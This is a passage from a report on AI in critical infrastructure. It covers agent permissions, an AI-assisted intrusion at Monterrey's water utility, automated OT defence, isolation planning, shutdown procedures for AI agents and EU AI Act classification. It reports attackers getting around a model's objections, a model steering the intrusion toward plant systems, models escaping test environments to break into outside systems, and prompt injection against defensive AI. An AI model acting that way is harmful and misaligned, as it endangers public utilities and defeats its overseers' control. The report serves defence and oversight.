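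Replacing old controllers would remove some of these difficulties, since newer ones can support secure protocols and user accounts. CISA treats replacement as a gradual task for procurement. It also notes that companies often leave the security features of modern protocols disabled to make equipment easier to connect. Buyers should confirm that the installer has turned on authentication.

### Low-risk tasks or wider use

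The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and to consider whether they could simplify or abolish a repetitive task instead. After the gym-booking incident, the Australian Signals Directorate extended the advice about low-risk tasks to individuals. But the six agencies also acknowledge that agents already support critical work in infrastructure and defence, and their guidance includes controls for high-stakes actions. They recommend "graduated autonomy", under which an agent gains independence in steps and could move beyond low-risk tasks.

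There are reasons to take that route. Maintenance planners spend time on paperwork that an agent could do, and people make serious mistakes too. Lee of Dragos sees "tremendous promise for efficiency" in industrial AI, though he argues that adoption is moving faster than security monitoring. The OT Cyber Coalition wants policy to support AI-enabled cyber defence in OT, where a slow response can also do harm. A blanket restriction would give up these benefits even where an agent made fewer mistakes than staff.

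The agencies' caution is still sound for now, because few companies can show how often their agents make dangerous errors. But companies can easily misapply the term "low-risk", because a task can look safe when the agent's permissions are not. Work on a cost-reporting service looks low-risk, yet Kiro could delete the environment it ran in. A company should judge the risk by the worst action an agent's permissions allow, not by the task it assigns. Summarising maintenance reports is therefore high-risk if the agent has administrator rights.

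A reasonable next step for the water company would be to let the agent place small orders for parts without approval. If supervisors carefully reviewed 300 independent orders and found no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 1%. At ten orders a week, this would take 30 weeks, and the company would have to repeat at least part of the review after a major change to the model. An error rate just under 1% may be acceptable for orders that purchasing staff can cancel, but it would be far too high for pump commands or firewall changes. A few hundred successful orders would also provide almost no evidence of how the agent would handle those tasks.

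## An AI-assisted intrusion at a Mexican water utility

A company's limits on agent permissions apply only to agents it has installed itself. In January 2026, an intruder in the office network of the water and drainage utility for Monterrey, Mexico, used commercial AI models to do much of the technical work. One of the models found a system next to the control network and tried to log in. The attempt failed, and investigators found no sign that the intruder reached the plant's controls.

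### The wider campaign

The intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, a cybersecurity company, recovered many of the attacker's files. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit reported breaches at nine agencies and the theft of 195 million identities with tax records. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations as well as the utility. SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, so the size of the theft is disputed.

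Gambit asked Dragos, an OT security company, to examine the files from the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Anthropic's Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the tools and revised them when they failed, while OpenAI's GPT models analysed the collected data and wrote reports in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and used publicly known methods, but Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks.

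The models' built-in safeguards did not prevent this, and the attackers got around Claude's objections to some requests. Anthropic later banned the accounts involved, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. A utility can't rely on an AI company to stop an attack in time.

### A server between the office and the plant

The attacker asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Within hours of the attacker entering that network, Claude had found a server running vNode, software that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. The attacker had not asked it to look for operational technology (OT) and showed no real knowledge of the subject. Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it a valuable target and recommended trying to get in.

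The server's login page required only a password. Claude read the vendor's documentation and ran two rounds of automated password guesses, all of which failed. The attacker then turned to stealing data elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered any control system or saw any information about the plant's operation.

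The public accounts do not explain why the guesses failed. The utility had probably replaced the default password with one that was hard to guess. The server may also have limited the number of attempts, or the attacker may have given up early because other data were easier to steal.

A strong password would have defeated password guessing. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹², or about 3 × 10²¹, possible values, so a billion guesses would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. But an intruder already in the office network may find the password in a saved file or record it as an employee types it. A second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device, would still protect the server in that case.

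It is also unclear what a successful login would have allowed. Dragos says the platform provides both monitoring and control, but the accounts do not show whether this installation could send commands to pumps.

### How much the case shows about AI-assisted attackers

Both investigating companies sell security services and benefit from attention to such attacks, but Dragos is restrained in its conclusions. It has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously, and it found that the models added no new methods specific to OT.

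That assessment dates from May 2026 and describes what attackers had done, which may be less than the technology allows. One of the models in the Mexican campaign, GPT-4.1, is far behind the best models of late 2026. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a test of hacking ability that OpenAI had run on its models with the usual safeguards turned off. The models left their test environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face to get the test's solution. The test did not involve industrial equipment, but it showed that AI can plan and carry out a long series of attack steps. Infrastructure operators should therefore prepare for more capable attackers than the one at Monterrey.

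Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* cites Amazon's finding that another attacker, who spoke Russian, used several AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network devices in over 55 countries. Many companies use such devices as firewalls, so a break-in can weaken the boundary meant to protect a plant.

### Lessons for companies that install AI

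Many AI projects need a server like the one in Monterrey to supply readings to a maintenance model or digital twin. Installing AI can create a new target, or give more people and programs access to an existing one. A company should protect such a server as part of the plant, even if it is in the office network, and allow connections only from the few computers that need it. If the AI only reads data, a one-way gateway can prevent someone with a stolen password from reaching the pumps.

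Plant documents need similar care. Claude had only public manuals and whatever it found on the network, but an intruder who took over an employee's account could question a fault-finding assistant that holds the plant's own drawings. Even if the company limits the assistant to documents for the current job, security staff should look for sudden questions about equipment outside an employee's work.

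Even purchasing records can be useful to intruders, because they may reveal which controllers a plant has and who maintains them. SOCRadar lists 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records among the data taken from the Monterrey utility. A company should check its purchasing files for technical details before giving them to an office chatbot.

Dragos points out that far more criminals know how to attack office systems than industrial ones. An AI model that recognises industrial software can direct these office-system attackers towards plants. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) draws the same conclusion for water companies and adds that they have less time to react once someone enters the office network. A small utility can no longer assume that its unusual equipment will deter intruders.

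### Attacks on US water systems

Attackers did more damage to US water systems in 2026, apparently by simpler means. In April, the EPA (2026) and three other federal agencies warned that attackers linked to Iran were breaking into OT at water and wastewater systems and had disrupted some of it. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in July attackers hit more than 100 systems in the sector that were reachable from the internet.

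CISA (2026) found that attackers had changed the passwords on PLCs to lock staff out and had disconnected some of the controllers. The attacks led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The city of Braham, Minnesota, had to take its treatment plant offline temporarily, according to ES&E Magazine's *FBI, EPA warn of cyberattacks targeting PLCs at multiple U.S. water utilities*. By October, the attacks had affected hundreds of systems in at least 12 states.

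Investigators had not publicly identified the July attackers when the Maryland Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* appeared, although the attacks coincided with a rise in Iranian-linked activity. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* cautions that several attackers may have been involved.

| | Monterrey | US water systems |
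|---|---|---|
| Route towards the plant | Through the office network to a server linked to the plant | Directly from the internet to exposed devices |
| Passwords | No guess succeeded | Many devices had default passwords or none |
| Separation | A login stood between the intruder and the link to the plant | Many devices shared a network with unrelated systems |
| Reported use of AI | Much of the technical work | None in CISA's July warning |
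| Effect | Stolen office records, with no known effect on the water supply | Staff locked out, boil-water notices and manual operation |

The comparison suggests that basic security mattered more than the attacker's use of AI. CISA tells utilities to take PLCs off the internet, replace default passwords and accept remote connections only from known computers. They should also keep a clean backup of each PLC's program in case an attacker changes its password.

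A utility first has to know which of its devices are exposed. CISA warns that even well-run utilities may have mobile-network modems that a vendor installed and nobody recorded. The federal government has the same difficulty. Greig reports that only 7 of 22 civilian agencies in a government audit had fully met a requirement to list their connected OT and similar devices, although the lists were due in September 2024.

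AI makes these weaknesses more dangerous. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory the NSA and four other US agencies published in August, warns of attackers who use AI-generated scripts against exposed controllers, with energy and water among the main targets. The agencies believe the attackers are probably studying the equipment and preparing for later disruption. They write that AI greatly reduces the skill and time needed to develop such tools.

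These scripts imitate legitimate monitoring software, so staff at a company that is installing AI may assume that an unfamiliar program reading a PLC belongs to the new project. The company should keep a list of approved monitoring programs and the computers they run on, and set an alarm for any other program that contacts a controller. The NSA and its partners also recommend alerts for unauthorised write commands and for changes without a matching work order.

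### The case for automatic defence

If an intruder can find the link to a plant within hours, people have little time to respond. A security team that works 40 hours a week is absent for 76% of the week. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a SANS Institute survey in which industrial security incidents had risen 1.7-fold and detection had slowed. These figures support using AI that can block traffic or isolate a device without waiting for approval.

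Participants in a closed roundtable of government, industry and researchers broadly agreed that threats at machine speed increasingly require "machine-assisted defense", according to ATARC's *Cyber–AI Convergence* (2026). They also thought success would depend more on good governance and human judgement than on how sophisticated the model was. Security experts told Alspach, for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (2026), that AI makes specialised equipment easier to attack but also gives defenders new ways to protect it.

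The OT Cybersecurity Coalition reached its November 2026 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It groups its 18 proposals into stronger basic security, AI-enabled defence in OT and better resilience during disruption. They include more secure product design, protection for old systems that nobody can patch, and money for poorer utilities. The coalition's published summary does not specify how much authority defensive AI should have, which could range from sorting alarms for staff to disconnecting a pump controller.

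### The danger of a wrong block

John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice was excellent but about 15 or 20 years late. He said some old systems cannot be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, and taking them offline could disrupt power or water. Strand was criticising security recommendations in general, but his point applies even more strongly to a program that isolates equipment within seconds. Wrongly isolating a PLC has the same immediate effect as some of the July attacks, because staff can no longer control it from their screens. An intruder might also trigger the isolation on purpose.

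The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) takes a middle position, allowing AI to sort alerts and carry out several prepared response plans at once, at machine speed, while people oversee high-impact decisions. In uncertain cases, AI should only propose how to contain the attack. A person should approve destructive or irreversible steps, such as restoring a system or returning data to an earlier version.

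The agency also recommends human approval for "state-changing" actions. A strict reading would require approval each time the AI blocks a connection, so it could do little at machine speed. A more practical reading is that engineers approve a response plan in advance, including the exact connections the AI may close, and the AI decides only when to use the plan.

Whether a particular block should be automatic depends on the harm on each side. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *A* the harm an attack would do before a person could respond, and *B* the harm from a wrong block. If the block would stop the attack completely, waiting has an expected cost of *pA* and blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is better when:

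*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

Suppose an attack would cause $100,000 of damage before anyone could respond. Wrongly ending a vendor's remote session delays a repair and costs $1,000, so the AI should end the session if the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Wrongly cutting off the main pump controllers costs $300,000, which raises the threshold to 75%. An alarm that is right 27% of the time would justify ending the session but not cutting off the pump controllers.

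Night staff would reduce *A* and raise both thresholds, which weakens the case for automatic blocking. The formula is unsuitable where a wrong block could injure someone, because engineers should exclude such actions whatever the expected cost.

### Which defensive actions can be automatic

An action is a good candidate for automation if staff can easily reverse it and the physical process does not depend on the affected connection. The table applies this test to a typical water plant.

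| Action | Result if the AI is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Save logs and alert staff | Wasted time | AI |
| Slow down repeated login attempts from the office network | An employee waits a few minutes | AI, while control-room screens stay available |
| Isolate an office computer | One person cannot work | AI, unless the plant needs that computer |
| End a vendor's remote session | A repair takes longer | AI, unless the vendor is changing a controller at that moment |
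| Close the link between the office and control networks | Planners and office AI lose live data | AI, if tests have shown that the plant runs safely without the link |
| Isolate a PLC or control-room computer | Staff lose sight or control of equipment | Control-room staff |
| Stop a pump or change a setpoint | The water supply may suffer | Control-room staff, with independent safety equipment for emergencies |
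| Restore a server or reload a PLC's program | The plant may lose recent settings or run the wrong version | Engineers and control-room staff together |

Defensive AI reads logs and messages that an intruder can influence, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection. It should therefore not have a general right to edit firewall rules. Instead, it could send one of a few fixed requests, such as "close the vendor connection", to a separate program that refuses everything else. The program could also limit how many sites the AI may disconnect in an hour, since one faulty update might otherwise cut off every pumping station at once.

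A company can begin by having the AI record what traffic it would have blocked. Engineers then check each decision against what the plant was doing at the time, including during storms and maintenance, when unusual traffic may be legitimate. Even after a successful trial, staff need a way to interrupt the AI, as the Australian Signals Directorate advises for agents in general.

If the AI closes an outside connection, it should stay closed until a person has investigated. Reopening it after a fixed time would let a patient intruder back in. But the plant may then have to run for hours or days without its vendors, its cloud services and any AI in the office network, so the company needs to know beforehand that the plant can do this.

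## Planning to isolate a plant and run it without AI

CI Fortify is a government programme that prepares infrastructure operators to keep essential services running while their control systems are disconnected from other networks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published the first guidance in October 2025, and CISA runs a US version. On 28 July 2026, the two agencies released more detailed advice with the FBI and partners in other countries (CISA, 2026).

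### Three months without outside connections

Under the Australian guidance, a company should be able to cut its vital OT off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. It should also be able to rebuild that equipment completely from offline backups that staff have tested. CISA asks for safe isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and tells companies to assume that in a conflict, attackers will already have some access to the control network. Rebuilding matters because isolation does not remove malicious code that is already inside.

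The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (July 2026) describes six steps to prepare for isolation. A company lists the minimum set of systems it needs to deliver its service. It identifies critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and sets a delivery target for them, for example in litres of water a day. It then groups equipment by importance and exposure, maps every outside connection, builds points where staff can physically disconnect the plant, and writes and tests an isolation plan.

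The mapping step is likely to reveal unexpected dependencies. A control network may rely on the office network for logins, backups, virtual machines or the time of day. If two clocks in an isolated plant drift apart by one second a day, an on-site optimiser that rejects readings more than 60 seconds old would start to reject good ones after two months. The agencies recommend periodically isolating all vital systems together, since testing only some of them may miss such dependencies. They also want a paper copy of the plan.

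Neither document discusses AI, but a company can use the first step to classify an AI system. If the plant can meet its delivery target without the system, the company can leave it outside the vital set and plan to run without it. If the plant needs the system, the company also has to bring the model's servers, data and login service inside the boundary.

### What stops and what has to continue

The agencies illustrate gradual isolation with a fictional electricity transmission company. The last column of the table applies the example to AI.

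| Step | What the company disconnects | Effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the plant | Vendors and engineers at home can no longer adjust or repair it |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Engineers have to work on it at the plant |
| 3 | All links between OT and other systems | Cloud and office models lose live data, and digital twins outside the plant cannot send requests |
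| 4 | Less important links to other companies' OT | Forecasts lose data from neighbouring networks |
| 5 | All remaining links | Only AI that runs entirely within the vital systems can continue |

Starting with remote access makes sense because half of the incidents in a 2025 SANS Institute survey began with unauthorised external access, often through a vendor's maintenance connection, according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. The company should define the trigger for each step in advance but allow staff to skip steps, because an AI-assisted intruder may not leave time for all five. At Monterrey, Claude found the server next to the control network within hours. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had since issued guidance on containing intrusions by AI agents faster.

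For a water company, the main losses might look like this.

| What the company loses | What stops | What must continue | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model that forecasts demand | Daily pumping plans | Enough water in the tanks for the morning peak | A printed demand table for each season |
| Vendor's remote link | Remote repairs, updates and perhaps licence checks | Repair of vital equipment | Trained staff, spare parts and manuals on site |
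| AI optimiser for pump pressure | Frequent setpoint changes that save electricity | Pressure within the safe range | A fixed timetable in the PLCs |
| Fault-finding assistant | Document search and suggested causes | Safe diagnosis and repair | Procedures and drawings kept at the plant |
| Predictive maintenance model | Early warnings of failure | Detection of dangerous faults | Local vibration alarms and inspections |

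The maintenance model might keep working during a long isolation. The agencies say that data diodes may let some data flow, although they advise companies to consult specialists first. Readings could then still leave the plant, and office staff could phone the control room with a warning.

Software licences can stop even AI that runs on site. A program that must contact its vendor every 30 days would fail a month into a three-month isolation. CISA has asked suppliers of control systems to identify contract and licensing terms that hinder isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*.

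Companies also need to recalculate how long their supplies would last without AI. Suppose an optimiser has cut a waterworks' chemical use by 10%, and the company stores enough for 90 days at the reduced rate. Without the optimiser, the stock lasts only 81 days. The agencies expect companies to compete for fuel, chemicals and repair crews in a crisis, so it could be hard to buy chemicals for the missing nine days.

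### Incident guidance written mainly for AI developers

A company may also need to stop a single AI system while the rest of the plant stays connected. The most recent US guidance on such incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The US government currently calls AI "super intelligence", or SI. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance followed a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

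The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. The ten voluntary practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Several suit a plant well, and a company should write a policy that links defined scenarios to responses, build ways to stop an agent quickly, and run drills. It should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in its security settings.

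The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that breach its limits. Their examples include unauthorised movement of physical actuators, such as valve motors. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become such an incident. If a maintenance agent tries to contact a PLC and fails because there is no network route, the company should investigate the attempt even though nothing happened to the plant.

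Actions caused by prompt injection do not count as control incidents, because the agent was following an attacker's instructions. This distinction helps investigators, but control-room staff who see a valve closing unexpectedly cannot tell whether the agent is faulty or under attack. They need one shutdown procedure that works in both cases.

### Shutting down one AI system

Suppose the water company's AI optimiser writes pressure setpoints directly, and staff notice the pressure rising for no clear reason. The following procedure combines the agencies' practices with the needs of a working plant.

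1. Anyone on shift may order the stop. They tell their colleagues and note the time.
2. Staff switch the PLC to local setpoints, so that it ignores the optimiser. The PLC keeps running the pumps.
3. A named member of staff takes charge of the pressure. They compare the reading with an independent gauge, then move the setpoint back to a value on a printed list, in small steps to avoid a pressure surge.
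4. Engineers block the optimiser's account and network connection. They cancel its credentials and look for scheduled tasks or other copies that could restart it. They leave its computer switched on if this is safe, because its memory may hold evidence.
5. Engineers compare the PLC's program and settings with an offline backup and reload them if they differ.
6. The security team copies the evidence to storage that neither the AI nor ordinary accounts can change. This includes the model version, its inputs and outputs, every command it sent, the historian's readings and the actions staff took.
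7. Engineers find the cause, fix it and test the result. A named manager then decides whether to restart the optimiser, at first only as an adviser.

The order of the second and fourth steps matters because, if staff unplugged the optimiser first, the PLC might keep holding its last setpoint, which could be the dangerous one.

Johnson reports that the October guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That suits an AI laboratory, but control room staff cannot wait for an executive while pressure rises. The AI should be easy to stop and hard to restart. Isolating the whole plant is a bigger decision because it affects customers and neighbouring utilities, so a duty manager whom staff can reach at night should give the order.

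A recent backup is not always the right one to restore. If the optimiser has been adjusting settings for months, last week's backup includes those adjustments. The company should keep a set of values that engineers approved before the optimiser was put in control, and update it whenever the plant itself changes.

Restoring a computer quickly can also destroy evidence, because reloading it erases what was on it. Staff can avoid this by installing the clean backup on a spare computer and keeping the original for investigators. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having spare equipment ready for rebuilding a plant. For a cloud model, much of the evidence is on the vendor's servers, so the contract should require the vendor to preserve it. The contract should also let the company stop the AI without the vendor's consent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed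 a workshop with more than 400 participants, lists the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as one of the matters that still need work.

### When other work depends on the AI

A vendor may provide a way to disable the AI, but people and programs that depend on its output will still need that output. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down 8,850 kilometres of fuel pipeline as a precaution after a break-in to its office systems, and the US east coast had fuel shortages for a week. The Australian Signals Directorate cites this as an example of how office systems and OT depend on each other.

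An AI forecast can create the same kind of dependence on a smaller scale. Suppose that every evening a scheduling program uses an AI model's forecast of the next day's water demand to set how far to fill a tank. Staff switch the model off at 22:00. If the scheduler treats the missing forecast as zero, it leaves the tank at its reserve of 2,000 m³. The town uses 500 m³ an hour in the morning, so the tank could be empty after four hours. If the scheduler reuses the previous day's forecast instead, the tank may fill normally, but nobody notices the missing data until the weather changes.

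Each AI output should have an expiry time, and every program that reads the output needs a safe default to use once it expires. To find those programs, the company can switch the AI off in a planned test and see what else stops working. The AI should stay off for at least as long as anyone keeps using an old output. A one-hour test would not reveal, for example, that planners download a forecast every Monday.

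A simpler controller that takes over automatically protects the process, but staff may still have more work than they can do. Suppose an optimiser changes the setpoint at each of 20 pumping stations three times an hour, and a person needs two minutes for each change. Making those 60 changes by hand would take 120 minutes of work every hour, so two people would have to be on duty at all times. That takes about eight full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A timetable with four changes a day at each station needs less than three hours of work a day, and the PLCs could follow most of it automatically. The timetable would use more electricity, but the company could realistically keep to it for three months.

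### How ready companies are

In the SANS Institute survey cited earlier, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. Three months is about 45 times as long. However, an isolated plant does not have to be run manually, since its PLCs and supervisory system can keep running without outside links. The survey result is more relevant to the worse case in which attackers have damaged the control system or staff no longer trust it.

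Isolated operation without AI can last a long time. The SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that 22% of organisations had a security incident in the past year. About 40% of the incidents disrupted operations, and nearly 20% took more than a month to fix. The last figure is imprecise because the survey had just over 330 respondents, so it represents only about 14 organisations. Only 14% of respondents felt fully prepared for emerging threats. All these figures are self-assessments, and a company that has never tried manual operation may be too optimistic.

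Staff also need to remember how to run the plant. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Similarly, a waterworks operator might still be able to operate a valve but no longer be able to predict the tank level an hour later.

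Evidence about AI in particular comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain part of the fall. No similar measurement from an infrastructure control room appears to be public.

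New staff are a separate problem, because they may never have learned the manual method. If 10% of a control room's staff leave and are replaced each year, about 41% of the team will be new five years after the AI is installed. A company could run the plant without AI for one shift a month and include a false sensor reading in simulator exercises. Trainers should time how long staff take to notice the error, since the pilots' results suggest that this ability fades sooner than the ability to move the controls.

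### Gartner's forecast of a national shutdown

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted in February that misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster said the cause may be "a well-intentioned engineer, a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal" (announcement also in Digital Terminal, *Gartner Predicts Misconfigured AI Could Shut Down Critical Infrastructure*). Gartner considers a safe override mode essential.

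Gartner's forecast is an expert's judgement about a plausible kind of accident. Gartner does not appear to have published a probability, a count of similar failures or a definition of "shut down", which could mean anything from one power station to a national grid. The forecast also covers the G20's 19 individual countries over almost three years, to the end of 2028. If each country had an independent 1.3% chance of such an event each year, the forecast would be slightly more likely than not to come true.

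Even 1.3% may be too high at present, because AI in direct control still seems to be rare, infrastructure in most countries is run by many separate companies, and PLC limits and safety systems can stop a bad command. But the risk could rise quickly if vendors build the same AI into their standard control systems, because one faulty update could reach many plants at once.

Isolation would not prevent the accident Gartner describes, because the mistake would already be inside the plant. A range check rejects the entry if an engineer types a pressure of 53 bar instead of 5.3, but if the engineer mistypes the limit, allowing a change of 2.0 bar an hour instead of 0.2, the check will accept commands it should refuse. A second engineer should therefore confirm every change to a limit, and the company should try the change at one pumping station before sending it to the others.

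## The EU AI Act's rules for critical infrastructure

The nine agencies' guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will make some similar measures compulsory from 2 December 2027. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its requirements to high-risk ones, without banning AI from infrastructure.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended for use as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system in a waterworks is therefore high-risk under this point only if it is intended for use as a safety component.

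### What counts as a safety component

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition. A component now qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

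The provider, meaning the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, determines its intended purpose. According to the amending regulation, systems meant solely for purposes such as efficiency, automation or better performance have no safety function.

Recital 55 of the Act describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A data centre can run without a fire alarm, but people may die if the alarm fails during a fire. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

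The same recital excludes components used only for cybersecurity. This makes sense for a program that alerts staff to intruders. But the exclusion also seems to cover defensive AI that can isolate a pump controller, as long as cybersecurity is its only purpose, and isolating the controller may leave staff unable to adjust the water supply.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, lists six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, reducing its consequences, and supervising another safety system. In each case the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Companies should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm if the AI failed.

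The draft also treats an AI system as high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has identified its user as a "critical entity" under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a 2022 law on protecting essential services. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system would be outside the rules at a company without this status. A pressure monitor could therefore be high-risk in a large city but not in the next town, where the utility may have fewer staff to notice the monitor's errors.

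The Commission excludes oil, hydrogen and the nuclear parts of nuclear power stations from point 2. It includes natural gas treatment, so a plant like Fadhili would be in a covered sector if it were in the EU, but a synthetic rubber plant like Yokkaichi would not. AI in rail systems and aircraft is outside point 2 but can still be high-risk under separate rules for regulated products.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version, but none appears to have been published by early December. The draft predates the new definition of a safety component, so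 the final version may differ.

### Classifying four systems

The table assumes that a critical entity in the EU uses each system.

| System | Probable classification | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Water-pressure monitor | High-risk | High |
| Maintenance predictor | Not high-risk if independent protection remains | Moderate |
| AI controller for pump pressure | High-risk if a failure could burst a main and nothing independent would prevent it | Low |
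| Language-model adviser | Not high-risk for document search; unclear for live alarms | High for search, low for alarms |

The pressure monitor is the easiest case because the recital names it. The Commission lists AI pressure sensors as high-risk and mentions no exception for systems with a mechanical relief valve as a backup, though a company might argue for one.

The draft supports arguments both for and against classifying the maintenance predictor as high-risk. It counts the detection of worn parts as a safety function if neglecting the repair could directly lead to physical harm. But it excludes a predictor for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently, and another for roads because it is only one precaution among several. A model that monitors a generator that has its own vibration alarms and safety instrumented system resembles the excluded examples. If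 the vendor sold the model as a replacement for inspections and alarms, the case for calling it high-risk would be much stronger.

The AI controller is the hardest to classify. It might, for example, set a water company's pump pressure to save electricity. The Commission excludes systems that only optimise performance, but a wrong setpoint could burst a main, so this controller may meet the second condition in the definition. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that this condition can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. The Commission also classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, although it manages traffic as well as preventing collisions.

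Recital 55 describes safety components as unnecessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, this could exempt a controller because the plant has come to depend on it, which would defeat the purpose of the law. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a company should treat such a controller as high-risk unless independent equipment would prevent the harm.

A language model that only finds procedures has no direct safety function, but it is less clear whether an assistant that explains live alarms has one. The Commission excludes from the high-risk category a system that warns grid staff of an impending outage, but includes anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdown procedures. EPRI's alarm assistant for grid staff could fit either description. The Commission also includes a real-time translation tool that transport staff need to communicate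 with drivers, so a language model can be high-risk even if it does not control any equipment.

The Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose falls within Annex III, so an "advisory" system can still fall within it. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting documents to another format, but must document its reasoning and register the system. A specific recommendation about the case at hand does not count as a preparatory task. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than the exemption allows.

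When AI components work together, the Commission also assesses them as one system, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by splitting a high-risk agent into modules that each look harmless.

### Duties of the provider and the infrastructure operator

The Act calls a company that uses AI in its work a "deployer". For infrastructure, this is usually the infrastructure operator. The main duties for high-risk systems are as follows.

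| Subject | Provider | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it safely | Assign trained people who have the authority to do this |
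| Accuracy and robustness | State the accuracy and make the system resistant to errors and faults | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Cybersecurity | Protect against attacks such as data poisoning | Follow the security instructions, as well as other cybersecurity law |
| Serious incidents | Report them to the national authority and investigate | Tell the provider immediately, then the authority |

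Six months of logs may not be enough for a plant. If a maintenance model drifts for a year before a bearing fails, the logs from when the drift began may already be gone. A company should keep its logs for at least the interval between major inspections.

The Act requires providers to make the people overseeing an AI system aware of automation bias. A company could still meet the formal requirement by naming a supervisor, even if the oversight is poor. Testing whether the supervisor catches planted errors would reveal this.

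An infrastructure operator also takes on the provider's duties if it builds a high-risk system for its own use, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a water company bought an energy optimiser and then relied on it to prevent burst mains, it would need the technical documentation and risk assessment that it might otherwise expect from the vendor.

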